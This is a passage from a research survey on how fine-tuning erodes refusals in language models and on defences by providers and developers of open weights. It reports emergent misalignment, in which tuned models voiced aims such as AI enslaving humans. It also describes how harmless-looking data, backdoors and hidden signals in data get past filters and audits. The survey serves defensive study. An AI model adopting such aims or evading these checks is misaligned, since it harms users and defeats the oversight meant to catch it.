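Qi and colleagues had already noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more harm. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argued that the damage often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, it failed to refuse 16.0% of harmful requests. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and training length reduced this to 4.6% and raised the model's score for following ordinary instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

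Their explanation is that refusals persist only while the weights stay fairly close to their original values. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared well before ordinary performance did. Models whose weights had moved further during fine-tuning also tended to refuse less. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, left refusals in place for all but 3.7% of harmful requests.

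The results are less reassuring for the somewhat newer models in the same paper. Better settings reduced the failure rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a small version of Microsoft's Phi-3. Few companies would want to release a chatbot that still fails to refuse about one harmful request in eight. Scores on harmless requests also fell, from 88.6% to 80.0% for Qwen, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

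#### The case against the data

Kim and colleagues' own results are some of the best evidence that the data matters. In the comparison where Dolly and Alpaca led to failure rates of 16.0% and 18.5%, another harmless dataset, ORCA, led to 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. ORCA also gave a better utility score than Dolly. Because ORCA was safe under the same poor settings, those settings can't fully explain the failures with Dolly and Alpaca.

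Fraser and colleagues tested the same question in a different way. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers with the same training procedure. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the strongest position on this side in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They derive theoretical limits on how much capability a model can gain from fine-tuning without losing safety, and relate these limits to how similar the new data is to the safety data. Such limits show that some trade-off exists, but not that it is large for a typical business dataset, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it often isn't.

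#### How the two fit together

The two sides conflict less than they seem to. In the simplest form of training, the total change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_{t} g_t$$

where η is the learning rate and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at step *t*, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest. Kim and colleagues mainly changed η and the size of the batches. Fraser and colleagues changed the gradients, because a model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway. Either change can keep the weights near their starting point. (Most real training algorithms rescale the gradients, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

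How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the direction in which it changes the model's behavior, as well as the size of the change. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data weakened refusals fairly little in two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B. Harmless data weakened them much more when it gave normal, helpful answers to requests the model had initially tended to refuse. Such data trains the model to answer instead of refusing, and this change can spread to harmful requests.

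When fine-tuning stops a model from refusing harmless requests, the effect doesn't always spread to harmful ones. Wang and colleagues compared two datasets of harmless requests that one Llama model initially refused about equally often, 91% and 94% of the time. After training on the first, the model failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, compared with only 5% after training on the second. The second dataset had a superficial regularity, which the first lacked, that let the model learn a narrow exception. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

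This kind of accident could easily happen in ordinary business use. A hospital or law firm might fine-tune a model because it refuses too many legitimate questions, using examples of the answers it should have given. Nobody would flag these examples as harmful. Wang and colleagues also found that mixing in ordinary data only partly reduced the effect.

Harmless examples also differ in how much they weaken a model's safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) finds that a small set of unusual examples from a harmless dataset can severely damage it, so a company can't assume that a dataset is safe just because most of its examples are typical.

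No one can yet reliably predict the damage from a description of the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, though less than harmful data did. Wang and colleagues found only modest damage from ordinary harmless data in a set of models that also included Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different data and tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A customer who wants to avoid weakening refusals by accident should start with cautious settings, but can't rely on them alone.

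### Emergent misalignment

A refusal test can miss another kind of damage. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it.

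Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20% of its answers, it gave malicious advice or expressed harmful aims, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

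Three control experiments help to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so programming data alone was not to blame.
- Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not only their content.
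- Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did accept them, but did not show the broad misbehaviour. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused harmful requests.

The last result matters most for measurement because a provider that tests a tuned model only with harmful requests could approve it even if it gives dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

#### How common is it?

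The rate on the eight questions is inflated. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose these questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. For each of two random seeds, they trained one copy of each open-weight model on insecure code and another on secure code. They counted only the difference between the two copies, to exclude damage that fine-tuning on any code would have done. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with only one seed.

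Other training data produces the effect much more readily. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different pretraining data, some of it chosen to encourage good behaviour. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice and on reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues cite work in which such datasets affected models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

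The format of the examples explains part of this difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as computer code without changing its content, and training on it then caused much less misalignment. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when tests required them to answer in a code format. A tester should therefore put some questions in the same format as the customer's data.

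#### Can stopping early prevent it?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had earlier reported a less hopeful result for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, in which misalignment appeared after about 40 steps, while performance on the task was still improving.

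Early stopping takes little effort and is worth trying, but it only works if someone tests for misalignment throughout training. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a copy as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so with 720 answers per model, they could have missed a small increase.

#### What causes it?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code causes misalignment by weakening the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues trained a pretrained Qwen model on the same code, and it gave misaligned answers even though it had no safety training to lose. It did so at a higher rate than the chat version, but the comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model replied to everything in code, so they had to place their questions inside a programming task.

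Another explanation is that the model takes on a general "evil" character. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that found features that seem to represent this character and reduced misalignment by suppressing them. Li and colleagues dispute this explanation. In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated after training on bad medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

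They propose that the misbehaviour spreads more to questions that resemble the fine-tuning data. For 822 questions, they measured each one's distance from that data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Questions closer to the data got worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best-performing layer of each model. Still, a tester could use the same measurement before training to decide which questions to ask afterwards.

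According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers cannot yet test the rival explanations against one another because studies have supported them with different data and models. The paper offers a benchmark for doing so that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and records refusals, capability and coherence separately.

Inspecting the data before fine-tuning may not reveal the danger. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a GPT-4.1 model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers had this model generate sequences of numbers, then removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned.

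## Protecting a fine-tuning service run by the provider

The provider runs the training and holds and hosts the finished model, so it can do more than inspect the training data, which isn't enough on its own. When the tutoring company uploads its 5,000 conversations with pupils, the provider can screen the file, change how the model learns from it, test or repair the result, and monitor how people use the chatbot. Each measure has a drawback and a known way of failing.

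### Screening the upload

Before training starts, the provider can run a filter over every example and reject the file if too many fail. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried three existing filters on the 100 harmful examples they had used against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of these, Perspective and Detoxify, are tools for detecting abusive language.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
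|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 examples the worst possible grade. People can ask politely for help with a crime, which probably explains much of why a filter for abusive language detects fewer harmful examples than a model that evaluates the meaning of a request. OpenAI was already screening fine-tuning files at the time, but its system let all 100 examples through.

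Providers now describe stricter checks. According to guidance Microsoft had published by early 2025, its service automatically checks training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer pays nothing for the failed job and receives a message naming the categories of harm. OpenAI's screening has apparently changed too. In a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file for containing "too many examples" that broke its policies, even though OpenAI's public moderation tool had checked every example and flagged none.

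Stricter screening also blocks legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that failed because Microsoft's checks found violence in 70 items of the validation data. The customer needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but this permission did not apply to the training checks. These two posts illustrate the kinds of mistakes screening makes but don't establish how common they are. Screening also requires the provider to inspect data its customers may consider private, and having a large model read every example costs more than running a small filter.

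Even a perfect detector of harmful text would not fully protect a fine-tuning service. It would not flag ordinary harmless data, which can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Attackers can also deliberately use data that looks harmless. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, showed on OpenAI's service that such data can train a model to behave harmfully without being detected.

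### Mixing in safety examples

Ordinary fine-tuning has no term for preserving refusals, so the simplest change to the training is to add one. The provider mixes its own safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{customer}} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta) \;+\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{safety}} -\log p(r_j \mid s_j, u_j;\, \theta)$$

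where *r*<sub>j</sub> is the refusal for safety example *j*. Any weight change that makes these refusals less likely now increases the second sum.

Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with their 100 harmful examples. Without safety examples, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 91.8%. Adding 10 safety examples reduced it to 72.1%, 50 to 26.4%, and 100 to 23.0%. That is a large improvement, but still well above the original model's rate of 1.8%.

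The method helped less against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions, the rate was 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples lowered it to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 lowered it no further (22.1%). Qi and colleagues suggest that a few examples of refusals can't fully replace the reinforcement learning used in the original safety training. Each added example also makes training longer.

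#### A secret prefix

*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea of a backdoor to make a few safety examples much more effective. The provider generates a string of 150 random tokens and puts it in front of the system prompt in each safety example, but not in the customer's examples. During training, the model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests. When the customer later uses the model, the provider adds the same string to every conversation without showing it to the customer.

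With 11 such examples, one for each category of harm, the method nearly undid the effect of 100 harmful examples on Llama 2 7B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
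| With 11 prefixed safety examples | 3.64% | 14.91% |

Ordinary mixing needed 300 safety examples to reach a similar level on Llama 2 (4.73%). The prefix had to be present both in training and in use. When Wang and colleagues trained with the prefix but omitted it in use, the rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. Adding it only in use, to a model trained on ordinary safety examples, made almost no difference.

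The model didn't learn to refuse every request that comes with the prefix, which would have made it useless, since the provider adds the prefix to every conversation. Scores on general tests were about the same as after undefended fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues argue that a few examples can strengthen the link the original model already has between harmful requests and refusals, but that the model has no similar tendency to refuse harmless requests for the prefix to trigger.

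A more realistic test used an upload of 1,000 dialogue-summarising examples and 100 harmful ones. The prefix reduced the rate from 72.00% to 10.55%, and the summaries scored 0.46 instead of 0.48 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. Training took about 14% longer per pass through the 100 harmful examples, and every later conversation includes 150 extra tokens.

The defence depends on keeping the prefix secret, because a customer who learned it could include it in the training data and teach the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues therefore chose random tokens over a sentence that someone might guess. A provider could limit the damage from a leak by generating a new prefix for each job. The method also requires the provider to control every conversation, so it can't protect a model that the customer downloads. The experiments used models from 2023, and no later test on a current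 commercial model appears to be public.

### Reducing the influence of harmful examples

Mixing adds examples meant to counter the harmful ones, but the model still learns from the harmful ones at full strength. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the influence of the harmful examples in two stages.

The first stage takes place during safety training, before any customer uploads data. It trains the model to refuse while also minimising

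$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \;-\; \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

*L*<sub>harm</sub> is the model's error on a set of harmful answers, and the second term is the lowest error that changing the weights by at most ρ could reach. The difference measures how much a small step could teach the model to give harmful answers. If it is close to zero, harmful examples produce small gradients and barely move the weights at first.

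Small steps can still add up, so the second stage changes the fine-tuning itself. For each example in a batch, the algorithm compares the probability the model gives to the customer's answer *a*<sub>i</sub> with the probability it gives to a standard refusal *r*, and turns the result into a weight:

$$v_i = \log\frac{p(a_i \mid u_i)}{p(r \mid u_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

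Here τ is a setting that controls how strongly the weights differ. A model with intact safety training is more likely to refuse a harmful request than to comply, so the harmful example gets a low score and a small weight. If a batch holds a maths problem with a score of 2 and a harmful example with a score of −3, and τ is 1, the maths problem gets a weight of 0.993 and the harmful example 0.007. To keep the weights reliable, the first stage also trains the model to remain more likely to refuse than to comply after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

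Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. Their method reduced the average share of harmful answers from 33.57% to 7.04%, while average task performance rose slightly, from 62.61% to 63.51%. On school maths problems, the first stage alone reduced harmful answers from 23.94% to 13.02%. Adding the weights reduced this to 4.44%, and training the model to keep preferring refusals reduced it to 1.24%. On the newer Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the method brought the share of harmful answers below 1%.

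The average includes one weak result. The rate was under 1.5% on three of the tasks, but it was still 24.18% on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Nguyen and colleagues trained on that task for 100 passes through the data instead of 20, and open-ended instructions probably resemble harmful requests more than maths problems do. A chatbot business is more likely to upload data like AlpacaEval than film reviews. Protection also weakened considerably at ten times the standard learning rate, though a provider can forbid that setting.

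The weighting formula may cause two further problems. The weights in a batch always add up to one, so they can only shift influence from harmful examples to harmless ones. If both examples in the batch above were harmful and scored −3, each would still get a weight of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues tested datasets that were up to 25% harmful, so their results provide little evidence about a customer who uploads only harmful examples. The method would also give low weights to harmless requests that the model tends to refuse. For the hospital that trains a model to answer more medical questions, this would protect the model's other refusals but reduce the change the hospital paid for.

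### Holding on to complete refusals

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeHold, which doesn't try to identify harmful examples and so can also handle a wholly harmful upload. Tian and colleagues designed it after noticing that a refusal can fail halfway. When they fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful data and gave it 110 harmful requests, 83 of its answers began as refusals and then turned harmful. Protecting only the first few words, where ordinary safety training has most of its effect, would not have helped in those cases.

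The provider keeps eight harmful requests, called probes, and one standard refusal of two sentences. At every training step, the algorithm minimises

$$L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\, L_{\text{anchor}} + L_{\text{path}}$$

*L*<sub>customer</sub> is the usual error on the uploaded data. *L*<sub>anchor</sub> measures how far the model's predictions for the first token of its answer to each probe have moved from those of the original model:

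$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

Here *q*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) is the original model's probability for token *v* on probe *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) is the current one. The penalty is zero when the two match. With only two possible openings, the penalty would be about 1.76 if the probability of the refusing one fell from 0.9 to 0.1. *L*<sub>path</sub> is the model's average error on every token of the standard refusal, so it also covers the rest of the answer after the opening.

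Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on a dataset of only harmful examples, 300 in total, and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. For comparison, they ran five earlier defences, including Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, and SafeMERGE, which repairs the model after training. The table gives averages over the five models.

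| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.03% | 4.34% | 41.95% |
| No defence | 95.08% | 58.95% | 38.17% |
| SafeMERGE | 82.75% | 16.62% | 34.51% |
| Lisa | 47.37% | 10.76% | 34.76% |
| SafeHold | 23.05% | 2.73% | 48.41% |

Both added terms mattered. Anchoring alone left the models answering 71.91% of harmful requests, and training on the complete refusal alone left 43.34%.

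SafeHold made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, but the original models were not very safe and already answered half of the harmful requests. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The undefended models answered 95% of harmful requests yet refused 59% of harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile and casts some doubt on the refusal figures. The results are also very sensitive to the weight on *L*<sub>path</sub>. For one DeepSeek model, halving it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 34.75% to 69.65%, and doubling it raised the share to 59.19%. The default setting had the best average on all five models, but Tian and colleagues compared the settings on the same tests they used for their main results. A provider would probably have to tune the method again for its own model, and may see a smaller benefit.

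SafeHold adds eight probes to every training step, which is a noticeable overhead when the customer's batches are small. Nobody has yet published results for it on a large commercial model.

### Testing and repairing the finished model

After training, the provider can test the model before anyone uses it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. It blocks the model if too many answers in any one category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. Using a separate threshold for each category prevents an average from hiding the damage in one of them. Microsoft also evaluates tuned models before customers can deploy them.

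Unlike screening, an audit can catch accidental damage from harmless data. But a model close to a threshold may pass on one run and fail on the next, and changes to the audit can make a model fail even though the customer changed nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned to plan data analyses, failed OpenAI's audit, although a model trained with the same data and settings had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

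An audit covers only the behaviour it tests. One made up entirely of harmful requests would miss emergent misalignment, and one that checked only for refusal phrases would have passed the 83 answers that began as refusals and then turned harmful. A backdoor can hide damage from an auditor who doesn't know its trigger.

If a model fails, the provider can reject it or try to repair its weights. Safe LoRA adjusts the customer's add-on so that it changes the model only in directions considered safe. Antidote, by Huang and colleagues, deletes the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers. SafeMERGE combines selected layers of the tuned model with those of the original. Nguyen and colleagues point out that repair has the advantage of depending less on the settings used in fine-tuning. But it may remove some of what the customer paid for, or leave too much of the damage. In the comparison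 by Tian and colleagues, SafeMERGE only reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 95.08% to 82.75%, although that was after training on purely harmful data, which is probably the hardest case for a repair.

### Monitoring the model in use

The provider can still block harmful answers while people use the model, with separate classifiers that don't depend on the model's refusals. Probes that read the model's activations may also help. Tian and colleagues trained simple probes on three models after harmful fine-tuning, and the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though the models answered at least 97% of one set of harmful requests. Because they trained new probes for each tuned model, the result doesn't show that a probe built for the original model would still work. A provider might therefore need to train a probe for each customer,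 which would add to the cost of every job.

Account monitoring examines users rather than single answers. Under its *safety checks*, OpenAI may block individual users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious, and an organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access. OpenAI asks its business customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. This works for the tutoring company, which wants to keep bad users out, but not when the customer is the attacker. Monitoring also catches misuse late, because the provider may have to see several harmful requests before it can recognise a pattern.

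### Why checking items one at a time is not enough

Filters, audits and output classifiers usually judge one training example or one answer at a time, so an attacker can succeed if every item looks acceptable by itself. Judging many items together can reveal more. Suppose that 1 job in 1,000 is malicious, and that a certain kind of unusual example is twice as likely to appear in a malicious file as in an honest one. One such example raises the odds of an attack only to about 1 in 500, which is too low to justify rejecting the file. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes an attack about as likely as not.

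Real examples are rarely independent. The customer in Ayala's post had 70 flagged items for one innocent reason, so a provider that only counted them would have become more confident in the wrong answer with each one. A person or a model has to consider what the whole dataset is for.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, tested an AI agent that examines the dataset and the tuned model together and gives the whole job a risk score. It caught about half of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. This is good progress on attacks designed to get past simpler checks, but the agent isn't accurate enough to reject customers automatically. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. A provider would need people to review the flagged jobs and would also have to pay to run the agent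 on every job.

Combining defences is therefore safer than relying on the best one. In experiments for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another. The combination should match the threat model. SafeHold or a secret prefix limits what a harmful upload can do, an audit catches accidents, and output classifiers catch some of what the others miss. But nobody has shown that these layers fail independently, so a provider shouldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate the overall risk.

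If the remaining risk is too high, the provider can limit who may fine-tune its models. It could check a company's identity, ask what the model is for, and offer the most capable models only to customers it knows. Vetting could also reduce false alarms, since a provider that knows a customer is building a violence classifier can allow violent examples in that customer's data. However, small companies and independent researchers may lose access. OpenAI already accepts jobs only from existing customers, and Microsoft set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for becoming a fine-tuning customer for GPT-4o, but both companies set these limits because they are winding down old products, not for security. Even a verified hospital with a good reason for fine-tuning can accidentally weaken its model's refusals, so the provider has to test every customer's finished model.

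## Making released weights resist retraining

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer screen uploads, audit the tuned model or block its answers. Any protection must already be in the weights and survive training that the developer doesn't control. Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive changes to a model's weights or internal activations. Most attempts at it adapt adversarial training. The main alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

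### From altered inputs to altered activations

The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues trains a model against the worst permitted change to its input. Latent adversarial training makes the change inside the model instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at one layer. The first part, *f*, turns an input *x* into activations, and the second part, *g*, turns the activations into an answer. Training then looks for weights θ that solve

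$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x)+\delta),\; y\big)\right]$$

The attacker's change δ now applies to the activations, and ε limits its size. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models from inputs that nobody had thought to test, not from attackers who can access the activations. They reasoned that a hidden fault may be easier to trigger by changing the activations than by searching for the right input.

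Researchers planted backdoors in an image classifier, retrained it separately with latent training and with adversarial training on inputs, and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that they had not used in training. Latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy by 68% more than training on inputs did. On Redwood Research's data about injuries, the advantage was only about 1%. In some settings, both methods made a language model more responsive to a planted backdoor.

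Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, simulated an attacker who seeks a specific harmful answer to each harmful request. The algorithm finds the small change in activations that makes that answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse despite the change. Combined with similar changes to the model's input layer, this worked well against jailbreaks. Attacks that supplied the opening of the answer succeeded against Llama 3 8B 48.8% of the time before the training and 6.8% after it, compared with 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. The combined method also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%.

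The method was less effective against retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues used unlearning to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking, then fine-tuned it repeatedly on two relevant examples. Without latent training, this recovered on average 74.7% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed, and adding latent training lowered that figure only to 59.9%.

#### Vaccine

A change to the weights also changes the activations, which gives a reason to expect some protection. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, its output for an input *x* becomes

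$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The second term acts like the δ of latent adversarial training. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured this shift on requests from a model's safety training and found that it grew with the share of harmful data in later fine-tuning. They suggest that the shift causes the model's refusals to fail.

Their method therefore trains the refusals to withstand it. With ε<sub>l</sub> as the change added to the output of layer *l*, the formula becomes

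$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)\|\le\rho}\; L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta;\, \epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)$$

Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the direction in which changing the activations would most increase the error on refusals. The second adds a change of total size ρ in that direction and updates the weights to make the refusals likely despite the change. Storing the changes for every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) applies them only to selected layers.

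Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training, while lowering performance on customers' tasks by at most 1.8%. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, where they fine-tuned three models on three tasks with some harmful data mixed in. In six of the nine cases, Vaccine left the model more harmful than ordinary safety training did. One possible reason is that Vaccine prepares the model only for shifts up to size ρ, whereas nothing limits the shift that fine-tuning causes.

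### Simulating the attack during training

A more direct approach is to train against the weight changes themselves. Let *A* stand for a complete fine-tuning run that turns the released weights θ into new weights *A*(θ), and let 𝒜 be the set of runs the attacker can afford. The formula is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(A(\theta)\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

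*L*<sub>safe</sub> is high when the attacked model is dangerous, and *L*<sub>retain</sub> is high when the released model is bad at ordinary tasks. The setting λ balances the two. Solving the inner problem exactly would require trying every possible attack after each small change to the weights, so current methods simulate a few short attacks instead.

#### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced this approach with a small text classifier. At each training step, their algorithm copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for *K* steps. It then adjusts the original weights θ to minimise

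$$L_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$$

where θ<sub>k</sub> are the copy's weights after *k* steps. The minus sign rewards starting weights from which the attacker makes poor progress, and the first term preserves the wanted skill.

The desired task was identifying a person's profession from a short biography, and the harmful task was identifying their gender. Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn the harmful task from ten examples. A classifier with two possible answers can maximise its error by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker could then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker correct for this.

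The defended model learned to identify gender no better than a network with random weights, even though the test attacker tried 50 combinations of settings and could train for up to 1,000 steps. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to produce this resistance. A version that only removed information about gender from the model's activations, without simulating fine-tuning, gave no protection.

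This is a strong result for a very small model and a single harmful task chosen in advance. Henderson and colleagues considered a defence successful if the attacker might as well start from scratch. That standard is less useful for a chat model, because an attacker who gives up on one model can often download another.

#### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Che and colleagues list as Tamper Attack Resistance. It first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Then, at each of 750 training steps for dangerous knowledge, the algorithm

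1. picks fine-tuning attacks from a prepared set and runs each for 64 steps on a copy of the model;
2. calculates which change to the attacked copy's weights would make it safer;
3. applies that change to the original weights, together with one that keeps the model's activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

Applying the attacked copy's gradient to the original model is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to trace how the starting weights affected all 64 steps of the attack.

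The choice of *L*<sub>safe</sub> mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, then quickly fell. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of dangerous text, which eventually blocked the simulated attacker at all 64 steps.

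They tested the result with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The best alternative in each subject was LLMU, an unlearning method.

| Subject | Undefended model | Best rival after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
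| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept far more of the knowledge suppressed than any other method, but it reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The figures after attacks are also averages, whereas an attacker needs only one attack that works. An average of 35.2% could mean that twenty attacks reached 28% and six reached 59%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against some attacks, especially LoRA-style fine-tuning and learning rates unlike those they had simulated.

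TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model, and the score for ordinary conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusals may be harder to protect because removing them leaves the model's knowledge intact, while an attacker who wants suppressed knowledge has to recover many separate facts.

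### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, accept that an attacker may succeed in changing the model and try to make the changed model useless. Their method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful training also degrade the model's ordinary skills.

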